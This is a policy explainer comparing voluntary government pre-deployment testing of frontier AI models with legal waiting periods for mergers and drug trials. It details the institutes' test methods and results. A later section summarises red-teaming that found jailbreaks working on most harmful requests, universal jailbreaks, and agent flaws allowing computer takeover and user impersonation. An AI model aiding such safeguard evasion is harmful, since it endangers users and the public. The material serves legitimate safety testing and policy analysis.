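# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models as a substitute for a legal waiting period

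## What a waiting period is and how it differs from early access

In voluntary pre-deployment testing, an AI company lets outsiders, usually the staff of a government institute, examine a new model before releasing it. Leading AI companies agreed in 2023 and 2024 to give the British and American governments this kind of access. No law required them to take part or to hold a model back until the testers had finished. By contrast, companies that want to merge, or to give an untried drug to volunteers, must notify a regulator and then wait a fixed number of days, during which the regulator can object.

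A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), conventional tools perform one specific task, whereas frontier AI can serve many purposes and its full potential is still unclear. This makes frontier models hard to assess. A drug has an intended use and a dose, but a model that drafts contracts may also be able to find flaws in a bank's software, and its makers may not know this until someone tries it.

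Pre-deployment testing means trying out a model before its release. When the US government announced a new round of testing in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials hoped to exchange information with the companies, spur "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a "clear understanding" of what the models could do. The timing matters because a company can still change the model before release, or the safeguards around it (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks). Release can be close to irreversible for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The Commons committee called such models difficult to control once released.

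The British tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, but add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Commons committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", and the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

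Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) follows that change at NASA. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable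 risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list includes no power to approve or delay a release.

A waiting period is a length of time, set by law, that starts when a regulator is notified of a planned act and during which nobody may carry out that act. The duty not to act during this time is called a standstill. An objection window is a waiting period in which the regulator may extend the ban by objecting; if it does not object, the act may go ahead when the period ends. American law has two familiar examples, each with a basic period of 30 days.

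### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger or acquisition to notify the government before closing. The law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), prohibits anyone from acquiring another company's voting shares or assets until both sides have filed a notification and the waiting period has expired.

The Act can require a filing only for deals above a minimum value, which for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, the parties must file only if their own sales or assets are large enough. Above the higher threshold, the size of the companies no longer matters. The thresholds rise and fall with gross national product. Some purchases, such as goods bought in the ordinary course of business,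 are exempt at any price.

Companies must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, and give them enough information to judge whether the deal may break antitrust law. The waiting period starts on the day the agencies receive the filing and lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders for their shares. The agencies may end the wait early. Before it expires, either agency may also demand more documents and information, known as a second request. That agency can then extend the wait for up to 30 days from the day it receives the full answer, so the total delay depends heavily on how fast the companies reply. If an agency sends its request on day 30 and the companies take 90 days to answer, they may have to wait until day 150 to close the deal.

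After that, the agencies need a court order to stop the closing. They file suit and ask a federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the deal while the case is pending.

Companies that close a deal early, or never file, face a fine for each day of the violation. The Act set the maximum at $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $53,088 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*). Closing a deal 30 days too soon could cost a company almost $1.6 million. In July 2026, two life sciences companies agreed to pay a combined $12 million to settle FTC allegations that they had structured a transaction to avoid filing. This was the largest payment so far for breaking the notification rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Secures Largest Penalty to Date for HSR Violation* (2026).

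Each agency must designate a senior official without direct responsibility for the case, whom a company can petition if it thinks a second request is duplicative or unduly burdensome, or that it has already complied. Even after a company has waited the full period, the U.S. Code allows an agency that did not act during that time to challenge the same merger later.

### Drug trials

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must generally first send an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In it, the sponsor of the trial describes the trial's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests, often on animals. Under the U.S. Code, the trial "may begin 30 days after" the government receives this material. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*,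 add that the sponsor may not begin the trial, and no investigator may give the drug to a human subject, until the application is in effect. It takes effect after 30 days unless FDA has imposed a clinical hold, or sooner if FDA allows it.

A clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. FDA can impose one without going to court, but only on grounds from a published list. Phase 1 trials are the first to use a drug in humans and generally involve 20 to 80 people. The grounds for holding one include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and an application with too little information to assess the risks. Because of that last ground, a sponsor cannot get through the waiting period by leaving out information it would rather not disclose. For later phases, FDA may also impose a hold if the trial plan is clearly deficient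 in design.

Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before issuing a hold. It can issue the hold by telephone and send the written explanation up to 30 days later. One commenter on the rules wanted holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, unless the safety and rights of subjects were at stake. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* defends the faster procedure on the ground that the system "gives reviewers little time to decide" whether a study should begin. This reasoning is sound, because with a 30-day review period, an objection that had to wait for appeals would often arrive after the first doses.

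Once a hold is in place, the trial can no longer start just because FDA has not responded in time. The sponsor can ask FDA to lift the hold, and FDA must answer in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its concerns.

FDA can impose a hold at any time, even after the initial 30-day waiting period has ended. A sponsor that disputes a hold can ask the reviewing officials to reconsider, suggest that FDA consult outside experts, and bring procedural complaints to an ombudsman. If a sponsor breaks the rules, FDA can terminate its application, and the sponsor must then end every trial under that application and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. FDA normally proposes termination first and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond, but it can terminate at once if there is an immediate and substantial danger to health.

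### Eight elements

Mergers and drug trials have little in common as subjects, yet the two schemes have the same eight parts.

| Element | Large mergers | New drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Buyer and target both file | Sponsor submits an application |
| Trigger | Value of the deal and, for mid-sized deals, size of the companies | Plan to test an investigational drug on people |
| Start of the clock | Agencies' receipt of both filings (in a tender offer, of the buyer's) | FDA's receipt of the application |
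| Standstill | No closing, usually for 30 days | No dosing for 30 days |
| Power to object | Second request extends the wait; a court can then block the deal | Clinical hold, by FDA's own order |
| Default if the regulator is silent | Deal may close | Trial may begin |
| Sanction | Daily fine | Termination of the application |
| Right of review | Petition to a senior official; court proceedings | Reconsideration within FDA |

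Both triggers are facts that a company knows before it acts, namely the price of a deal and whether it is about to dose a volunteer. The duty to notify applies even if nobody has judged the merger harmful or the drug dangerous, because regulators use the 30 days to make that judgment.

The rule for starting the clock needs care, because a company could otherwise run down the waiting period with an empty file. Merging companies may start the clock with an incomplete notification if they explain what is missing. But if a party has failed substantially to comply, a court must, on the agencies' application, extend the wait until it does (tender offers are an exception). In 2026, FDA proposed a pilot programme to get early trials under way faster. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the 30-day review would stay as it is and would begin only with the complete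 application. FDA hopes to save time by giving sponsors more feedback beforehand.

The default outcome determines who is worse off when a regulator is slow or understaffed. In both schemes, the regulator loses the chance to act in advance if it misses the deadline. This is a weakness of objection windows as a safety measure, and also much of their appeal to the companies subject to them.

### Licensing, bare notification and early access

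Under licensing, by contrast, a company cannot proceed if the regulator does not respond. A company may not market a new drug until FDA approves it. For generic drugs, the U.S. Code gives the government 180 days to approve or disapprove an application, or longer if the applicant agrees, but a late decision does not count as approval. The trial rules also require a form of licensing for some emergency research. If patients cannot give informed consent, the sponsor needs FDA's written authorisation before starting the trial. FDA must answer within 30 days, as it must for an ordinary trial, but the sponsor cannot start if FDA misses the deadline.

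Bare notification requires a filing but no standstill. If Congress removed the waiting period from the merger law and kept the filing requirement, companies would still have to report a deal, but they could close it the same day. The agencies would know about the deal and could sue, but the companies would already have combined.

Early access lets a government test the product itself, whereas antitrust officials and drug reviewers work largely from documents that companies have prepared. Under a voluntary access agreement, a non-binding understanding between a company and a government institute, the institute's staff can give the model their own questions and tasks and see what it does. Unlike a waiting period, however, the agreement leaves the company free to release the model at any time, whether or not the tests are finished and whatever they have found.

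The drug rules include something similar. FDA may comment on an application at any point, but under the Code of Federal Regulations those comments are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them, so the sponsor need not change anything. Sponsors still have good reason to listen, because FDA can also stop the trial.

Even without such a threat, an AI company might heed a government tester, or delay a launch, because it shares the tester's concern, cares about its reputation, or wants to avoid legislation. A de facto pause is a delay that no law requires but that would not have happened without the government's testing or request. It could benefit the public as much as a legal pause. Whether early access can substitute for a legal waiting period therefore depends on what companies and governments did when a model was ready for release.

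## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and whether they kept to it

In the summer of 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that three leading AI labs had agreed to give access to their models to a British government taskforce, which became UK AISI that November. In July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. They pledged, among other things, to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Sunak then sought a wider agreement on testing by governments, and announced one at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

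### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, ten countries and the European Union met nine companies to discuss testing. The companies were the seven that had made voluntary commitments at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), plus the French developer Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI. China attended other parts of the summit but not this session.

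The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records what the participants agreed. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. They also acknowledged that developers and governments needed to have the risks of new models "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries".

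The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model or set a length for the tests, and the word "access" does not appear in it. The phrase about models developed within a government's own country is awkward for a British institute because eight of the nine companies are American, although Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London. Under that wording, the US government would lead in most cases and the British government would collaborate.

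British officials described a firmer deal. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. When an MP asked about access, he said the companies had agreed to provide it. The institute similarly wrote, in a report published by the UK government, that nine companies had "agreed to work with governments" to test their next models before and after release.

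Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agreement "is not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The practical terms would be in separate access agreements, which the government was still negotiating with three labs. He called these "very complex documents" because they raised questions of commercial secrecy and security. The institute wanted to test each model in the form the public would get, and it wanted the companies not to train later models on the testers' questions. It was not asking for the models' parameters.

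Clifford argued for involving the state because companies lack the classified knowledge to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, and because they face commercial pressure to release early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 in 2022, when it had no serious rival. By late 2023, each month of testing meant a month of lost sales. This commercial pressure also casts doubt on the arrangement Clifford was defending, because a company that loses sales by waiting has the same incentive to cut short a government's tests as its own, unless something obliges it to finish them.

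Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the government had not chosen a law partly because legislating would take too long. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, she estimated that British legislation takes about a year on average, while the next models were due within six months. She also worried that a hasty law would stifle innovation. The timing argument was reasonable for the models of early 2024 but weaker for later ones, and Donelan herself expected every country to legislate eventually.

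In early 2024, after agreeing to the British tests, the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to China Daily, citing the Financial Times. The institute would not designate any system as "safe" or "hold responsibility for any release decisions", according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The UK government had presented the Bletchley agreement in a press release as a move away from companies having sole responsibility for determining safety, but in practice the companies still made the final decision alone.

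### The partnership between the institutes, April 2024

On 1 April 2024, Donelan and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between the two governments. This is a written record of what the parties mean to do together. It is more formal than a press statement, but normally creates no duties that a court would enforce.

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the terms of the memorandum, which placed no obligation on any company. Nearly all the terms describe what the institutes "intend" to do. They would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model", meaning one already released.

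The memorandum's main value for pre-release testing was that it let UK AISI and US AISI share findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024. UK AISI tested the model and shared the results with US AISI under the memorandum, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by MeriTalk. US AISI therefore had results on a leading American model two months before it had its own access agreement.

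### Reports of missing access, spring 2024

Before that launch, some people doubted whether the companies were cooperating at all. On 17 April 2024, the chair of the science committee, Greg Clark, asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had received access to the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), she replied that the institute was testing before and after deployment "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park", but that she could not name the models because the information was commercially sensitive. She said she expected "relevant action" where testers found risks, but did not say whether any developer had changed a model.

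Later that month, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the early access they had agreed to. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, named the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had shared a model before release. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the center called the most powerful publicly available model.

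Both accounts rest on Politico's reporting, which the British government neither confirmed nor denied when journalists asked. In May, Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department about the access problem, and a spokesperson replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The magazine printed no response from the three companies. The science committee wrote that the reports, if true, would undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, the changes that followed, and any developer that had refused access and why. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the request and adds that the department did not respond to the magazine's questions about it.

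Whether the three companies broke a promise depends on which version of the promise one uses. If Clifford's account and Politico's facts are both right, the companies had fallen short, at least for models that counted as the "next generation". A breach of the published statement is hard to identify, because in it the companies had only acknowledged that testing before deployment was important. Six months after the summit, even the committee of MPs responsible for scrutinising the policy wrote of a "reported agreement" and could not point to a text that settled what the companies had committed to.

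Access did improve in 2024, when UK AISI gained access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and had tested 16 models by November, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The total does not show how many of the tests took place before release, which was the point in dispute.

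### Seoul, May 2024

At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the Bletchley companies and newcomers from outside the West, such as China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

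In the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, the companies make "voluntary commitments", but these are more specific than the Bletchley statement. Under the first paragraph, companies will assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example from independent testers or their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States). Under the phrase "as appropriate", the company decides whether any outsider tests a particular model.

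Paragraph IV comes closest to a standstill. Each company must set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk below them. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the later American announcement contains a comparable promise. But each company defines its own thresholds, with government input where appropriate, and judges for itself whether its model has crossed them.

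In the last two paragraphs, the companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who was leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in Computer Weekly but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

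### The American memorandums, August 2024

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda that each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the company would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

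Unlike Bletchley, the announcement was explicit about access. But it sets no minimum time for testing, so a company could deliver a model a month before launch or the day before. Companies have no duty to wait for the results and face no consequence for bad ones. The announcement also does not define a "major" new model, whereas American merger law sets its threshold in dollars.

The memorandums themselves might be more precise, but NIST would not share them. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Public claims about their terms therefore rest on the announcement and on what the signatories chose to disclose, which do not show whether a company that delivered a model late would be breaking its agreement.

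The government gained access to models, which the institute had no power to demand, and a chance to develop its testing methods on them. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke of American leadership and hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on".

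OpenAI may have had a further motive. In the same week, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would regulate frontier models and, unlike a memorandum, carried penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta had each written to Californian lawmakers with concerns about it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "for many reasons, we think it's important that this happens at a national level". Jackson reads this as a dig at the bill. That is an inference, since Altman did not mention California, but the date and OpenAI's letter make it plausible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

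A company can sincerely prefer national testing and also find it convenient. Federal agencies are best placed to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and a company would rather deal with one tester than with fifty states. But in August 2024, the national option was also the only one without penalties.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to give Britain early access in the spring of 2024. A year later, it was the target of the best-documented complaint. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that Google had made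 the model available days earlier to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The document mentioned external testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They made the accusation in a letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, organised by the activist group PauseAI (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories based their complaint on the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing models. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and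 to name each model's testers and the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But the company told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

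The British institute tested the model when hundreds of millions of people could already use it, so the British government's part in the testing fell short of the Bletchley aim of assessment both before and after deployment. Google's conduct is easier to defend under the Seoul commitments, which require external tests only "as appropriate". The company said that it had run its own tests before release. It explained who had been involved five months late and after journalists had asked, but the commitments set no deadline. The parliamentarians' stronger point was about the word "experimental". A promise to test before deployment means little if a company can make a model available to the public and say that it has not yet deployed it.

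Other developers relied on similar gaps. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan. It released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the accompanying safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it when the parliamentarians wrote their letter. In these cases, companies decided for themselves when a voluntary promise applied to a product. The cases concern published reports, so they do not show whether governments had early access.

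During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary that year, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. The government later delayed its plans for legislation. In October 2025, an MP asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing mandatory. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute had tested over 30 models since it was founded and worked with developers before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration".

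## How the institutes tested models before release

A government test begins when a company offers an institute an unreleased version of a model. The two sides arrange access, then the institute tests the model, tells the company what it found, and may later publish a summary. How much the testers can learn depends on how long they have the model and what the company lets them do with it.

### The steps of a test

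The fullest public descriptions come from two tests that the British and American institutes ran together in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. The technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes four steps. Staff first tried the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then changed the instructions and test software to remove those faults, ran the full set of tasks, and reviewed and wrote up the results.

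The first two steps took up part of a limited period of access, but the scores would have meant little without them, because a model scores zero whether it lacks the skill for a task or a tool keeps returning an error. With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four techniques. The simplest is question answering, in which another model usually grades the answers and a human checks the grades.

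In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The test software sends it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command. The software runs that command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

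In expert probing, a specialist watches the model work and sometimes helps it. UK AISI's cyber specialists gave Sonnet hints or corrected its mistakes to find out how little help it needed to succeed. This is closer to real misuse than a fully automated test, since a criminal with some skill needs the model only for the parts he cannot do himself. On one hard task, Sonnet repeatedly found two of three flaws in a practice system but could not complete the central part of the attack, even with hints.

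The fourth technique is red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In these tests, they looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

### What the testers had access to

A company has to choose which version of the model to hand over. Testing a near-final version gives a better picture of the product customers will get, while testing an earlier one leaves more time to act on the results. The institutes received an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff built workarounds but warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

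Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get out of it. Testers turn the safeguards off to measure what the model is able to do, because otherwise a model that refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus scores the same as one that does not know the answer. For their work with the institutes in 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic supplied "helpful-only" models, versions without some or all of the usual refusals. Anthropic also supplied versions with intermediate levels of protection, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences.

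Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Testers who can read it are more likely to notice when a model nearly succeeded or succeeded only by luck. OpenAI also let UK AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, models that check conversations for harmful content, and this helped the testers find weaknesses in the safeguards faster. Anthropic gave testers the scores that its filters assigned to their attempts to bypass safeguards.

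Giving a model tools can reverse a test result. US AISI tested Sonnet on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts. When it could write and run code with standard biology software, it did slightly better than they did. The second result is more realistic because the human experts were also free to use outside tools, as anyone trying to misuse the model would be.

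Technical documents save time by helping testers decide where to look. Anthropic gave the testers details of how its safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and its exact rules on forbidden content.

Neither company lists model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, among the things it shared. With the weights, an institute could run the model on its own computers, examine its internal workings and retrain it to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. Companies have good reason to guard the weights, because anyone who steals them has the model. But a tester without them depends on the company to keep a working version of the model available until the tests are done.

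### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The institutes tested both for skills in biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. To judge whether each model added to existing dangers, they compared it with models already available to the public. For Sonnet, these were its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet.

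Most of the cyber tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. US AISI used 40 challenges from public competitions. UK AISI used 47, including 32 it had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. UK AISI graded its challenges by the skill they required, from "technical non-expert" through "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience) to expert. Both institutes gave each model ten attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

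US AISI tested AI development with nine tasks in which the model had to improve another AI model. It scored the results on a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (generally the best human result). UK AISI tested software engineering and general reasoning with tasks that would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
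|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber challenges (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber challenges (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The technical report on o1 gives the model's apprentice score as 46% in one summary line, but its detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

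Most of these differences are too small to rank the models. UK AISI tested Sonnet on only 14 apprentice challenges, so the difference between 36% and 29% is the difference between solving five and solving four. The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, so comparing its results gives a rough check on how stable the scores are. Its apprentice score rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, where UK AISI counted 13 challenges at that level. Its score for improving AI models fell from 57% to at most 49%. These changes are about as large as the gaps between rival models, though the institutes had changed some of the tasks and time limits between reports.

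The clearest finding is that o1 solved 18 of the 40 public cyber challenges, including every challenge that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI by reading records of the models' work and judging how realistic the challenges were. Matt Clifford had said that companies lacked this kind of expertise.

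In biology, US AISI gave each model 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. Both models did about as well as human experts at reading tables from research papers, and worse at interpreting figures and correcting laboratory procedures. When testing o1, US AISI also removed the answer choices from 200 of the 600 sequence questions. Most scores fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some answers by elimination, but the new marking was harsh, since many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 appeared to do worse than the experts when it answered once, but matched them when US AISI took its most frequent answer out of 20. Because of the cost, US AISI did not repeat this with the sequence questions.

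UK AISI also tested both models in biology but did not publish its findings. Withholding them may be justified, because a detailed account of a model's capabilities involving pathogens could help someone cause harm. But it also means that nobody outside the governments and companies can tell whether the British results were more worrying than the American ones.

Sonnet's safeguards performed poorly. US AISI found that variants of publicly available jailbreaks got the model to answer most harmful requests in every category it tried. An attack that UK AISI had prepared for the previous Sonnet worked, without adjustment, on 78% of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt and on 98% within five. UK AISI judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

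The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the launches. NIST's summaries don't mention any changes that either company made as a result. In both technical reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

The public learned the results four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), released with the model, mentions that the two institutes had tested "a version" of it and that their results are "not included in this report".

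### The safeguard work of 2025

In 2025, the institutes moved from measuring models' skills toward repeatedly attacking their safeguards, which led to documented fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work on 12 September. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, confirms that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. Most of what follows is therefore the companies' account of work that reflects well on them, although it is specific about what went wrong.

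According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built. CAISI then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after further work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

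UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products' settings, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters.

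For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so some of the attacks would have been much harder for an outsider. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, but only by using sophisticated methods and setting off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

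Both institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses the testers found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of them directly and responded to others by improving its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch would not have solved, so the company rebuilt part of the safeguards' architecture. Its staff were in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

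The results were much better than those the 2024 exercises had visibly produced. The testers had deeper access and more time, and they were looking for faults that an engineer could repair. A company can fix a filter in days, but there is no obvious repair for a model that is good at cryptography. Some of the benefit came after release, since CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a product that people were already using. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can yield more than a single test before launch.

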